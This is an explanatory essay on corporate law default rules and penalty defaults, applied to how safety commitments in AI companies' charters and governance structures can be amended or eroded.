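# Default Rules and the Erosion of Safety Commitments in AI Corporate Charters

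## What are default rules, and where do AI companies put their safety commitments?

A default rule is a legal rule that applies unless the parties choose something else. Most of American corporate law consists of such rules. Founders who file a page or two with a state government get a full set of rules for voting, management and lawsuits, and they can replace most of these with their own terms. Lawyers call this opting out. Some companies that build advanced AI have used this freedom to write safety commitments into their legal structure. The legal purpose of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The wording comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it first sells shares to the public.

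A company that can add such a clause can usually delete it, and the people who vote on the deletion are often the people its drafters wanted to restrain. So whether a commitment lasts depends a good deal on where it sits in the company's legal structure and who must consent to changing it.

### The parts of a company

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, the shareholders, whose main power is to elect the board of directors. The board manages the business or, more often, appoints and supervises the executives who do. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. A company may also divide its shares into classes with different rights and let one class elect some of the directors, in which case only that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic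 uses such a class to let a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose a majority of its board.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Judges defer to directors who meet both duties, even when the decision turns out badly. This deference is called the business judgment rule, and Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, presents it as the state's characteristic approach.

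That deference has limits when a lot of money is at stake. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story (Ortutay, 2026). The offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by rejecting it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. Public benefit corporations (PBCs), which include OpenAI and Anthropic, exist partly to avoid this problem. They are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct and a stated public benefit.

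A company's own rules sit mainly in two documents. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that the company files with the state. The bylaws deal with more routine matters, such as how to call meetings and what officers to have, and a bylaw that conflicts with the charter has no force. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, shareholders can always amend the bylaws, and the charter may give the board the same power alongside them. Policies that the board adopts rank lower still. (The 2018 OpenAI Charter, despite its name, is a public statement of principles and not a charter in this sense.)

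### Why Delaware

In the United States, the law of the state where a company incorporates governs the relations among its shareholders, directors and officers, wherever its offices are. Anyone may incorporate in Delaware without living or working there, and more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. The report credits a flexible statute, a specialist business court, an experienced local bar and a filing office that can process a document in half an hour. In the specialist court, the Court of Chancery, expert judges rule without juries and can draw on what Fortune (2024) described as 125 years of case decisions.

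OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Musk's xAI is the main exception among the large American developers. It began in Nevada and, since their merger, has been part of the rocket company SpaceX, which is also incorporated outside Delaware, as The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' and officers' liability, noted. Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation to Texas in 2024.

*DExit Trends*, a running count by the consultancy Analysis Group, lists twelve more large public companies that left Delaware in the first half of 2026, mostly for Texas. Yet by the same count, Delaware's share of companies going public in the United States rose from 77 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in that half-year. (The state's own figure for 2025 is nearly 70 percent.) New companies, at least, are still choosing Delaware, so its rules on changing a charter matter most here.

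### How a company amends its charter

A company can amend its charter, which Open Casebook's teaching text *DGCL Sec. 242* says is not a "forever" contract. The ordinary procedure is in section 242, part of the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter. The board passes a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, then puts the amendment to a shareholder vote. If holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve, the company files a certificate with the state and the change takes effect. Shareholders cannot start the process themselves, and the board can reserve the right to abandon an amendment even after they have approved it.

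Under that formula, not voting has the same effect as voting no, because an amendment needs a majority of all outstanding shares. If a company has 100 million voting shares and the holders of 70 million vote, an amendment that wins 45 million votes to 25 million fails, because it needs more than 50 million.

If an amendment would adversely alter the powers, preferences or special rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must also approve it separately. A company can also write a higher voting threshold into its charter, such as two-thirds or 85 percent, and can then remove that requirement only by the same higher vote. A few amendments don't need a shareholder vote. For example, a company can change its name without one unless its charter says otherwise.

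Section 242 expressly lists a company's "powers and purposes" among the things it may change, so a safety commitment in a purpose clause has no special protection. Amending the charter is simpler for a nonstock corporation, the form that Delaware nonprofits take, because a majority of its governing body can do it alone unless the charter gives members a vote.

### Kinds of rule

One share, one vote is the textbook default rule. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and technology founders often choose a different arrangement. Anthropic's S-1 describes a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders generally and is held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own.

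A mandatory rule is one that the parties cannot change by agreement. For example, Delaware shareholders must have a regular chance to elect directors, at an annual meeting or by written consent. If the company has not held the meeting within 30 days after its scheduled date, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to order one. The voting shares represented at that meeting will count as a quorum, even if the charter sets a higher threshold.

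Lawmakers also have to decide where to set a default. The usual advice is to pick what most parties would have chosen anyway, so that few have to go to the trouble of changing it. Lawyers call the result a majoritarian default, and shareholders' limited liability is a good example. Until 1967 every Delaware charter had to state whether shareholders would be personally liable for the company's debts. Hardly any founder would want that, so legislators turned the rule around, and shareholders now escape liability unless the charter imposes it. (Lawmakers sometimes do the reverse and set a penalty default, one that at least one party dislikes, to make that party speak up.)

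A menu rule is a term that the statute supplies but that applies only if a company adopts it. PBC status is one example, and cumulative voting is another. Cumulative voting lets shareholders put all their votes for directors on a single candidate. In a company with 1,000 shares and five board seats to fill, a holder of 200 shares has 1,000 votes and can put them all on one person. The other holders have 4,000 votes between them, which gives each candidate only 800 if they spread them over five, so the minority is sure of a seat. Under the default, the majority would win all five.

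One statute can combine several kinds of rules. A Delaware charter may free directors from paying damages for carelessness, which is a menu term, but it may not free them from liability for disloyalty, because that liability is mandatory.

### Where a safety commitment can sit

Delaware's default rules include no safety commitments. A charter must state a purpose, but "any lawful act or activity" is enough, and a founder who writes only that has made no promise to the public.

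The law used to be stricter about corporate purpose. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, a *Texas Law Review* article, describes an older system in which a king or legislature granted each charter separately and for a specific purpose. New York's Phoenix Insurance Company, for example, got its charter in 1807 to carry on the business of insurance. Shareholders could challenge acts outside the stated purpose, and the state could revoke the charter of a company that abused or neglected its privileges. Legislators gave up this system over the nineteenth century because it bred corruption, and purpose clauses lost most of their detail. An AI company that writes a specific purpose into its charter today is reviving the older kind of clause, but mostly without the state enforcement that came with it.

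A charter clause is only one of the places available. The main ones run roughly from the most formal to the least.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit's charitable purpose | The nonprofit's governing body, plus its members if the charter gives them a vote; charity law limits what it may do with assets it already holds | Chiefly the state attorney general |
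| A charter clause | The board together with holders of a majority of outstanding shares, plus any class whose rights suffer; a larger majority if the charter sets one | Shareholders, in the Court of Chancery; for a PBC's duty to balance interests, only those with a large enough stake |
| A trust or shareholder agreement | The parties, on the terms they wrote into it | The parties, and usually nobody else |
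| A board-adopted policy | The board, or executives to whom it has delegated the job | The board itself; outsiders only where a statute or contract gives the policy force |
| A public pledge | Management, at any time | Nobody, as a promise; regulators or investors may have a claim if the statement misled people |

The charitable purpose in the top row is less secure than it looks, because on paper it is among the easier things to amend. No shareholder has to agree. It is strong almost entirely because a public official with no stake in the company can go to court (right-hand column).

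Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil", is a familiar example from the bottom row of the table. The company featured it prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but it was not binding, as Ortutay notes, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it. Safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they test for and respond to severe risks from their models, are usually one row up.

In practice, companies combine these layers. Anthropic's arrangement joins a trust agreement to a special class of shares, and the charter defines what those shares can do. Judging how firm the arrangement is requires reading both documents, because a weak amendment clause in either could undo the other.

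### Forms of erosion

Erosion means any change that leaves a commitment weaker than it was when the company adopted it, even if the text stays the same. The most obvious form is repeal. For example, Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. The company dropped that status in May 2024, and CNBC reported the change from state records only the following year, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

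A company can also weaken a commitment without changing its wording by lowering the vote required to amend it. A clause that a bare majority can remove is much weaker than one that requires an 85 percent vote. Delaware law provides some protection, because only an equal supermajority can lower or remove a supermajority requirement in a charter. This rule does not cover thresholds in private agreements, where the parties' own terms determine how those thresholds can be changed.

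The company can also create a new body that can override the old one. Section 242 allows new share classes with rights superior to those of existing classes, and a charter may give some directors more votes than others. A mission guardian, meaning a person or body with no profit stake that holds power over a company to protect its mission, could then lose every vote even if it kept all its seats.

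Directors can reinterpret a company's stated purpose without a vote. Words like "responsible" and "benefit of humanity" give directors wide discretion, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter gives them more. Directors satisfy their duty to balance interests if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions would fail that test, so a board could interpret the company's purpose strictly one year and loosely the next without breaking any rule.

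Last, a power may go unused. If a guardian can dismiss directors but never does, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the guardian is deterring bad conduct or neglecting oversight. Disuse and reinterpretation are the hardest forms of erosion to study because neither leaves a dated filing, so counting charter amendments will underestimate erosion.

### The people without a vote

The economic case for letting companies choose their own rules assumes that the people who choose also bear the consequences. If founders and investors agree on a bad voting rule, most of the money lost is their own. This assumption fails for safety commitments, because when an AI model helps someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, most of the victims have no connection to the company.

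Suppose a safety clause costs shareholders $1 billion in expected profit and spares everyone else $10 billion in expected harm. Shareholders gain by voting it out, but the world loses $9 billion overall. In theory, the outsiders could pay shareholders to keep the clause, and any sum between $1 billion and $10 billion would leave both sides better off, but the outsiders are millions of people who cannot organise such a payment and mostly do not know the clause exists.

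Shareholders have some reason to prevent a disaster, since they live in the same world and a catastrophe could ruin their investment. Some founders also plainly care about more than money. But these motives lead them to account for only part of the harm, and the motives are weakest when safety is expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

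PBC law requires directors to weigh the interests of the people their company affects, but directors owe those people no duty that a court would enforce. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2 percent is $10 billion of stock. A mission guardian is meant to represent the people affected, but its power usually comes from a charter or agreement that insiders wrote and can change with the required votes.

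## Why would a law set a default that the parties dislike?

A legislature that leaves safety terms to negotiation still has to decide what applies when a charter does not mention them. A majoritarian default adopts the terms most parties would choose. Founders and investors would probably choose to avoid binding commitments, so this default, like Delaware's current one, would provide no protection.

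A default that the parties dislike, called a penalty default, can make them reveal information, because a party that wants something else has to ask for it. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner developed the idea in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989).

### Why contracts have gaps

Many contracts have gaps because filling them would cost more than it is worth. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a port will close and cost two companies $1 million. Lawyers would charge $5,000 to write a clause covering the closure, but the clause could save the companies only $1,000 on average, so they sensibly leave it out. If the port does close, a court can supply the term they would have written, and a majoritarian default does this well.

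Ayres and Gertner pointed out that a gap sometimes also remains because one party notices it and keeps quiet, since raising the subject would worsen its terms. A customer who would lose a large sum if a parcel arrived late may not tell the carrier, who would charge more. If the default already covers that loss, the customer has no reason to mention it.

Even when nobody is hiding anything, the majority's choice can be the wrong default. Schwartz and Scott (2016) show this with a simple model in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*. A share α of the parties prefers rule 1, which is worth b₁ to each of them. The rest prefer rule 2, which is worth b₂ to each. If neither group gains or loses anything from the other's rule, rule 1 is the better default only when

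α × b₁ > (1 − α) × b₂

Suppose the parties to two-thirds of contracts prefer rule 1 and value it at 100 per contract, while the parties to the rest prefer rule 2 and value it at 220. For every three contracts, rule 1 yields 200 and rule 2 yields 220, so the minority's rule is better. But if the minority would also get 50 from rule 1, that rule yields 250 and is the better default. Whoever drafts the default has to know the size of each group, what each gains or loses under both rules, and what opting out would cost. Schwartz and Scott doubt that lawyers around a conference table often know these things.

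### The missing quantity

American sales law supplies a reasonable price if the parties leave it out of their contract, as Boardman (2013) notes in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*. But courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity.

Suppose a bakery agrees to buy flour at $1 a kilogram, but the contract doesn't state a quantity. The market price then rises to $1.50. The bakery says it meant to buy 10,000 kilograms, which would make the contract worth $5,000 to it, while the miller remembers agreeing to 100. A court can look up the price of flour, but it would have to determine the quantity by weighing each side's testimony about what they intended. The parties could easily have written the quantity into the contract.

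If a sales contract leaves out the quantity, the default is zero. Ayres and Gertner saw this rule as a threat that makes people state the quantity while it is easy to do so. The rule can hardly be a guess at what the parties would have wanted, since no buyer and seller sign a contract in order to trade nothing. The quantity is mainly information for the court, whereas in Ayres and Gertner's best-known example the default makes one party inform the other.

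### Hadley v. Baxendale

In *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, the crankshaft of a steam engine broke at a mill in Gloucester. The owners hired a carrier to take it to Greenwich, where engineers would use it as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, which kept the mill idle longer, and the owners sued unsuccessfully for their lost profits. Under the court's rule, a party that breaks a contract owes the losses that ordinarily follow from the breach, plus any special losses that both sides had in mind when they made the contract. The carrier had no reason to think the mill could not run without the shaft.

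*Contract Remedies* (Posner, 1997) discusses such defaults among the "undercompensatory" rules, which award victims less than they would otherwise get. Ayres and Gertner argued that this shortfall gives customers with unusual losses a reason to disclose them.

In an invented example, a carrier has 100 customers, each with one shaft to send. A late delivery would cost 95 of them $100 each and the other five $2,000 each, but the carrier cannot tell which customers are which. With standard handling, 10 percent of deliveries are late. Express handling costs $50 more and cuts that to 2 percent. It would save an ordinary customer $8 on average, less than the extra charge, but would save a high-loss customer $160. Negotiating special terms takes $20 worth of a customer's time, and competition keeps the carrier's prices in line with its costs.

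Suppose the default makes the carrier pay every loss in full. With standard handling, it expects to pay out $10 for each ordinary customer and $200 for each high-loss one. It adds the average, $19.50, to everyone's price. High-loss customers say nothing, because they are getting $200 of cover for $19.50. Ordinary customers overpay by $9.50 but don't ask for cheaper terms, because asking would cost them $20. The carrier sends every shaft by standard handling, because express for everyone would cost $50 a shaft and save it only $15.60.

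If the default instead limits the carrier's liability to the ordinary $100, the carrier adds $10 to the price. A high-loss customer who keeps quiet pays that $10 and bears another $190 of expected loss, for a total of $200. One who speaks up pays $50 for express handling and $40 for full cover, and spends $20 worth of time negotiating, for a total of $110, so all five high-loss customers speak up.

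| | Carrier owes every loss | Carrier owes only ordinary losses, as in *Hadley* |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks up | Nobody | The five high-loss customers |
| Added to an ordinary customer's price | $19.50 | $10 |
| How high-loss shafts travel | Standard | Express |
| Total cost of delays, express handling and negotiation | $1,950 | $1,500 |

The result depends on the cost of negotiating. If negotiating took only $5 worth of time, the ordinary customers would ask for cheaper terms under full liability, and the carrier could infer that the customers who stayed silent were high-loss. Both defaults would then separate the two groups, but full liability would require 95 negotiations, compared with five under the *Hadley* rule. If negotiating cost more than $110, nobody would speak up under the *Hadley* rule.

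Speaking up can also hurt the party who does it. Schwartz and Scott point out that the other party may think worse of someone who asks to opt out, or charge them more. A carrier with no competitors could charge $90 more to anyone who admitted to a high loss, which would cancel the whole gain from admitting it.

The example also assumes that customers know what a delay would cost them. In *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, Adler (1999) argues that the standard theory wrongly treats these losses as certain. A miller may not know whether a late shaft will cost him $50 or $2,000, because that depends on which orders come in and whether a neighbour has a spare. Such a customer may stay silent even under a penalty default. In the follow-up, *Hadley Reprise*, Adler wrote that penalty defaults are still efficient, but in a narrower set of circumstances "than previously understood".

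### Do penalty defaults exist?

By 2006, about twenty articles had taken penalty defaults as a central topic. In a *Florida State University Law Review* symposium, the law professor Eric Posner (2006) argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* that the penalty default is a "theoretical curiosity" with no place in actual doctrine.

*Hadley* shows why the point is hard to settle. In the example above, 95 of the 100 customers are happy with limited liability, so the rule could just as well be called a majoritarian default that happens to inconvenience the other five. The rule would be worded the same way in either case, and only the reason for it would differ.

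Ayres replied in the same symposium with *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults* (2006). The missing-quantity rule seems to support him better, since it is so hard to describe as anyone's preferred term. Even Schwartz and Scott, who criticize the wider project, call it information-forcing. Their objection to penalty defaults is narrower than Posner's. They think courts arrived at a few such rules over many cases, but committees that draft model laws cannot invent new ones, because a good penalty default takes at least as much information to design as a majoritarian one.

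A legislature considering a new rule may not care much whether old contract cases contain an example of a penalty default. In a 2003 exchange with Posner, Ayres called it a straw man to suppose that leading scholars were trying to predict existing law. The more relevant challenge in the 2006 symposium came from the economist Eric Maskin, who asked whether penalty defaults have a sound theoretical rationale. Ayres took him to be saying that they are inefficient.

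### When the new wording informs nobody

Boardman looked for an answer in insurance law. Courts often read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that wrote it, a doctrine known as *contra proferentem*. The doctrine is a good test case because many judges apply it to insurers to punish them, hoping they will write clearer policies. Boardman concludes that it is a penalty default, so at least one exists, and that it works badly.

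The problem is how insurers can respond when they lose. For example, when policyholders first claimed for destroyed electronic data, courts disagreed about whether data counted as "tangible property". An insurer that loses such a case can add a definition that excludes data. This makes the policy clearer to the next judge, but a customer renewing a long standard policy will probably never see the definition. Boardman finds that in many cases the doctrine even widens the gap between what the insurer means and what the customer believes.

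Insurers also have little reason to make their policies easier to understand. Their competitors face the same penalty, and customers pay for it through their premiums, so an insurer that spent money on clearer policies might gain nothing. Boardman thinks the doctrine would work better if it aimed to inform courts rather than customers. The missing-quantity rule fits this view, because its audience is the court, which will certainly read the clause.

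### Ben-Shahar's rival theory

A different objection is that powerful parties will remove any default they dislike. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, starts with terms that divide the gains from a deal without changing their size. In one of his cases, *Oglebay Norton v. Armco*, a long-term contract for shipping iron ore had a price formula that stopped working. The court found that any price from $5.00 to $7.44 a ton was reasonable. No price in that range is more efficient than another, since each extra dollar for the shipper is a dollar less for its customer. Ben-Shahar proposes filling such a gap with the term the parties would have bargained for, which would be nearer to $7.44 if the shipper had more bargaining power.

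He concedes that this looks unfair but argues, in part, that the alternative is futile, because a strong party can opt out of a default that favours the weak one and usually will. The history of product warranties supports his argument. Courts developed an implied warranty that made sellers liable for damage from defective goods. According to Schwartz and Scott, manufacturers from the 1930s routinely disclaimed first the liability for consequential losses and then the warranty itself.

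His theory only partly fits safety protections. A protection that prevents a disaster changes the size of the gains as well as how they are divided, and most of the potential victims are not parties to the charter, so a court has no bargain with them to imitate. If a court imagined one anyway, it would have to give the public whatever it could have won by negotiating with the founders, which is close to nothing.

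His point about futility applies much better here. A pro-safety default will not keep protections in place at a developer whose founders and investors want them gone. But a penalty default can be useful even when the strong party opts out, because it is meant to make that party do so openly. The warranty disclaimers show how this can fail too. Once nearly every manufacturer disclaims, a disclaimer no longer helps a buyer tell good products from bad ones.

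### A hypothetical penalty default for AI developers

In the 2006 symposium, Bradley Karkkainen described a similar kind of default in environmental law, the "regulatory penalty default", which applies to a business only if it fails to make satisfactory arrangements of its own.

A hypothetical statute could require every developer of the most capable AI models to specify in its charter who may remove or weaken its safety protections, and by what vote. If a developer left this out, the strictest version would apply, and nobody could weaken the protections without the consent of the state's attorney general. Most investors would hate that default because it could block or delay changes when the company most needed them.

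Two developers fall under the statute. Steady believes there is a 5 percent chance that it will ever want to drop its protections, and Swift believes its own chance is 60 percent. Outsiders do not know which company is which. Either company would lose $2 billion if it wanted to drop the protections and could not, so the strict default has an expected cost of $100 million for Steady and $1.2 billion for Swift.

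Each company can opt out by stating in its charter that its board may remove the protections. Suppose that insurers and government customers read charters, treat such a clause as a warning sign, and take $300 million of business elsewhere. Steady keeps the strict default because it costs the company $100 million, less than the business it would lose by opting out. Swift opts out, so anyone who reads the two charters can tell the companies apart.

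The same statute can also do nothing but add boilerplate to charters. If opting out becomes so common that readers hardly care, and the clause costs a company only $30 million in lost business, Steady will opt out too. Its lawyers will probably copy the clause from Swift's charter. Both companies can then drop their protections whenever they like.

Readers can also learn about a company from the wording of its opt-out. Suppose a developer may instead give the decision to an independent trustee, who would refuse to drop the protections half of the time, and readers take this choice as a sign of a safe company. The trustee costs Steady $50 million on average and Swift $600 million. Steady will choose the trustee, but Swift will still prefer to let its board decide, even though it loses $300 million of business.

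| What the charter provides | Cost to Steady | Cost to Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the strict default applies | $100 million | $1.2 billion |
| The board may remove protections, and readers take this as a warning | $300 million | $300 million |
| The board may remove protections, and readers hardly care | $30 million | $30 million |
| An independent trustee must consent | $50 million | $600 million |
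| A trustee must consent, but the board can replace the trustee | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The trustee in the last row is a danger because the board can replace them. Such a trustee costs Swift almost nothing, so Swift can adopt a clause that looks much like Steady's. Readers who don't notice the board's power to replace the trustee will think both companies are safe.

These numbers depend on each company knowing in advance whether it will want to keep its protections, so Adler's objection applies with some force. A founder may sincerely expect to keep every protection and discover only years later, with a competitor ahead and money running short, how much the company wants to drop them. Such a founder has no reason to opt out early, so others learn nothing from the founder's silence. The strict default would at least be in force when the company was tempted to drop the protections,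 unless it could still opt out then.

### Conditions for success

A legislature would have to get the penalty roughly right. In the example without a trustee, opting out separates the companies only if it costs more than $100 million and less than $1.2 billion. If it costs less, both opt out, and if it costs more, both stay with the default, which then works much like a mandatory rule. No legislator will know these figures. But Schwartz and Scott's doubts are mostly about rules for the whole American economy. They accept that prediction is easier over a smaller domain, and there are only a handful of AI developers. The harder problem may be that a developer can reincorporate in a state without the statute, so the rule would have to apply wherever the company does business.

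The opt-out must also be visible. A charter is public, but readers learn little from a clause that refers them to a private trust agreement. The statute could require fixed wording that includes who decides and the vote required. It could also require developers to restate the clause when their models reach a certain capability level, because otherwise a five-person start-up could opt out in its standard paperwork years before anyone had a reason to read it. Tamar Frankel argued in the 2006 symposium that when a charter frees directors from damages for carelessness, courts should limit the waiver to the circumstances at the time of the vote and the information shareholders then had. Under a similar rule here, a vague opt-out would leave the strict default partly in force.

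It must also be hard to fake. A promise to "take safety seriously" doesn't restrict Swift, so Swift will make it. Swift will not readily copy a clause that would stop it from doing what it expects to want to do, so the power to replace the trustee matters more than the trustee's title.

Finally, someone who sees the opt-out must be able to act on it and have a reason to. In *Hadley*, the carrier hears about the idle mill and can send the shaft by express. A developer's charter has no such obvious reader. Investors read charters closely, but they may think Swift a better investment because it can drop its protections at will, and pay more for its shares. The statute would then reward the riskier company for disclosing its opt-out. Members of the public have the right incentive but, like Boardman's policyholders, most will not read the clause. That leaves readers such as an insurer who would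 have to pay for an accident, a government department choosing a supplier, or a regulator with the power to inspect a company that has opted out.

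## Which charter defaults persist, and which do companies contract out of?

A safety default for AI developers is still hypothetical, but American states have changed many other corporate law defaults since the 1980s, and researchers have measured how companies responded. Nearly all companies kept some of these defaults, but most opted out of others within a few years. Lawyers call a default sticky if it persists because changing it is costly or someone can block the change.

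### Fair price rules

A hostile takeover is a bid for a company that its board opposes. A successful bidder can replace the board, so managers have a personal reason to want defences.

In the 1980s some bidders made two-tier offers. A bidder might pay $60 a share until it held a majority, then use its control to force out the remaining shareholders at $40. Shareholders might have refused a single offer at the average price of about $50, but each would rush to sell for fear of getting only $40. *The Case Against Statutory Menus in Corporate Law* (Häusermann, 2012) describes a typical fair price rule, under which a bid at less than a fair price can proceed only if the target's board recommends it and a supermajority of disinterested shareholders approves. The rule protects shareholders from two-tier offers, but it also gives managers some control over bids that shareholders might welcome.

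Between 1983 and 1991, 27 states enacted fair price statutes. Three made the rule mandatory, 23 made it a default that companies could opt out of, and Georgia made it a menu rule that they could opt into. The other states had no such statute, but companies there could write the same rule into their charters.

Listokin (2009), in *What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do?*, used these differences to measure how much the default matters. Hansmann (2006), in *Corporation and Contract*, gives figures from an earlier draft of the study for the share of companies that had a fair price rule:

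| State law | All companies | Companies that went public after the statute |
|---|---|---|
| No statute | 20.4% | 9.5% |
| Rule applies only if adopted (Georgia) | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| Rule applies unless the company opts out | 98.4% | 97.0% |

If companies picked the rule that suited them best, and the wording cost little, the three groups should look similar. But fewer than 2 percent of companies changed the default in the opt-out states, where it favoured managers, while more than half changed it in Georgia, where the default of having no fair price rule favoured investors.

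Companies in Georgia may differ from companies elsewhere in ways that affect how much they want the rule. Häusermann reports that after the published study adjusted for this, the figures were 40 percent for Georgia and 28 percent for states with no statute. That cuts the gap from 36 percentage points to 12, and Georgia is only one state, so the benefit of a ready-made optional term is uncertain. Differences between companies are a much weaker explanation for why nearly all companies kept the opt-out default. Listokin concluded that, across the anti-takeover laws in the study, companies were considerably less likely to change defaults that favour managers than defaults that favour investors.

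### The charters of companies going public

Managers of an existing company can keep a default they like by never proposing a change. A company about to go public should behave differently, because its founders are choosing its terms anyway and investors will pay less for its shares if those terms are bad. The contractual theory of corporate law, which Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel developed in the 1980s, relies on this pressure to predict that founders will choose whatever terms make the company most valuable, and that companies with different needs will adopt different charters.

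Klausner's 2006 essay *The Contractarian Theory of Corporate Law* argues that real charters are far less customised than that theory predicts. He and Robert Daines had studied 310 companies that went public between 1994 and 1997. Apart from takeover defences, he found no significant variety in their charters or in more than 300 others he read for a later study, and he called them "plain vanilla".

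The charters differed mostly in how far they protected managers. In the Daines and Klausner sample, 43 percent of companies had a staggered board, which shareholders can replace only in stages, usually a third each year. A hostile bidder then has to win two annual elections to gain control. Other researchers found staggered boards in 36 percent of companies that went public from 1988 to 1992, and in 82 percent of those that went public in 1999. Companies rarely opted out of state anti-takeover statutes, even though they could have done so in the charter they were already drafting. No charter restricted the board's use of a poison pill, a device that makes it prohibitively expensive for a hostile bidder to buy a controlling stake.

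Daines and Klausner tested three ways these defences might make a company more valuable: by helping the board bargain for a higher price, by freeing managers from short-term pressure, or by protecting managers whose positions brought them unusually large private benefits. The data supported none of these and fitted better with the explanation that managers wanted to keep their jobs.

In a later survey, *Empirical Studies of Corporate Law and Governance*, Klausner (2018) warned that much research on takeover defences misunderstands how they work. This criticism applies less to Listokin's study than to most, because it counts the terms companies have and does not try to link them to profits. Still, a board that can adopt a poison pill without a shareholder vote has another defence, so shareholders may have had little to gain from removing a fair price rule.

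### Directors' liability for carelessness

Companies abandoned other defaults almost as soon as the law allowed it. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* suggested that courts would more readily find that directors had breached their duty of care. Insurance for directors was already becoming more expensive, and many people worried that good candidates would refuse to serve. Delaware responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7), the menu term that lets a charter include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness.

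Bebchuk and Hamdani (2002), in *Optimal Defaults for Corporate Law Evolution*, cite two counts of how many companies then adopted exculpation clauses. In a 1990 article, Roberta Romano reported that over 90 percent of her sample of Delaware companies had adopted them. Ten years later, Lawrence Hamermesh reported that 98 out of 100 Fortune 500 companies in states that allowed the clauses had done so. These counts include companies that adopted the clause when they first went public, and Bebchuk and Hamdani knew of no study that counted only existing companies that amended their charters. But since over 90 percent of companies adopted the clause in about four years, many existing companies must have amended their charters to add it.

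Until 2022, Delaware let charters exculpate only directors. Charters can now protect senior officers too, but not from claims by the company or on its behalf, so officers gain less protection than directors do. A company that already protects its directors must amend its charter to cover its officers.

### The duty to offer opportunities to the company

A director who hears of a promising deal that the company might want must normally offer it to the company first. This is part of the duty of loyalty, which most scholars regarded as mandatory. In 2000 Delaware let companies renounce their claim to specified kinds of business opportunity in advance. Eight more states had followed by 2017, when the first large study, Rauterberg and Talley's *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*, appeared.

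Prosper Marketplace, an online lender, is their example of a company with good reason to do this. Three of its four outside directors worked in venture capital, and the four sat on the boards of at least fourteen other companies. If one of them heard of a promising lending business, several companies could have claimed the right to see it first. Prosper waived such claims in its charter against any director who was not also an employee.

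Rauterberg and Talley used an algorithm to search millions of company filings from the 22 years to January 2016, according to Columbia Law School's *The Ties Between Loyalty and Shareholder Value*. They found more than 10,000 passages that might be waivers, classified a large share of them by hand and trained the algorithm on those to classify the rest. Well over a thousand public companies had disclosed or adopted a waiver, though earlier commentators had thought that few did. This count doesn't show what share of companies adopted waivers, and a company whose directors have no other business interests doesn't need one.

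Share prices rose by about 1 percent around the time a company first disclosed a waiver, although the rise was generally not statistically significant. A later study, *Disloyal Managers and Shareholders' Wealth*, used the different dates on which states passed waiver laws and found that the companies they covered went on to spend less on research and produce fewer and less valuable patents. Both findings could be right, because the first concerns companies that disclosed waivers, many of which had good reasons for them, while the second concerns every company under the new laws. Legislators mainly wanted to help small companies raise money but wrote the laws to cover companies of any size, according to a 2023 summary of the study on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. So companies' decisions to drop a default are weak evidence that shareholders are better off without it.

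In Delaware a board can adopt a waiver without asking shareholders, whereas Washington State requires a charter provision. Rules like these, which govern how a company can opt out of a default, are called altering rules. Rauterberg and Sanga think they offer a better approach than either mandatory rules or complete freedom of contract.

### Why some defaults stay

Scholars have offered four main explanations for why companies keep a default, and they make different predictions.

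| Explanation | A default that favours managers | A default that burdens managers |
|---|---|---|
| The default is efficient | Stays only if shareholders benefit too | Stays if shareholders benefit |
| Lawyers rely on familiar terms and shared precedents | Stays | Stays, unless there is an equally standard alternative |
| Companies leave future updates to the state | Stays | Stays, unless the alternative is also in the statute |
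| Managers control which amendments shareholders vote on | Stays | Goes, if shareholders agree |

According to the contractual theory, companies keep the defaults that are efficient for them and contract out of the others. This can explain exculpation clauses, since shareholders may have gained from attracting better directors. It explains fair price rules less well, because it is hard to see why a rule would suit 98 percent of companies in one group of states and only 20 percent in another.

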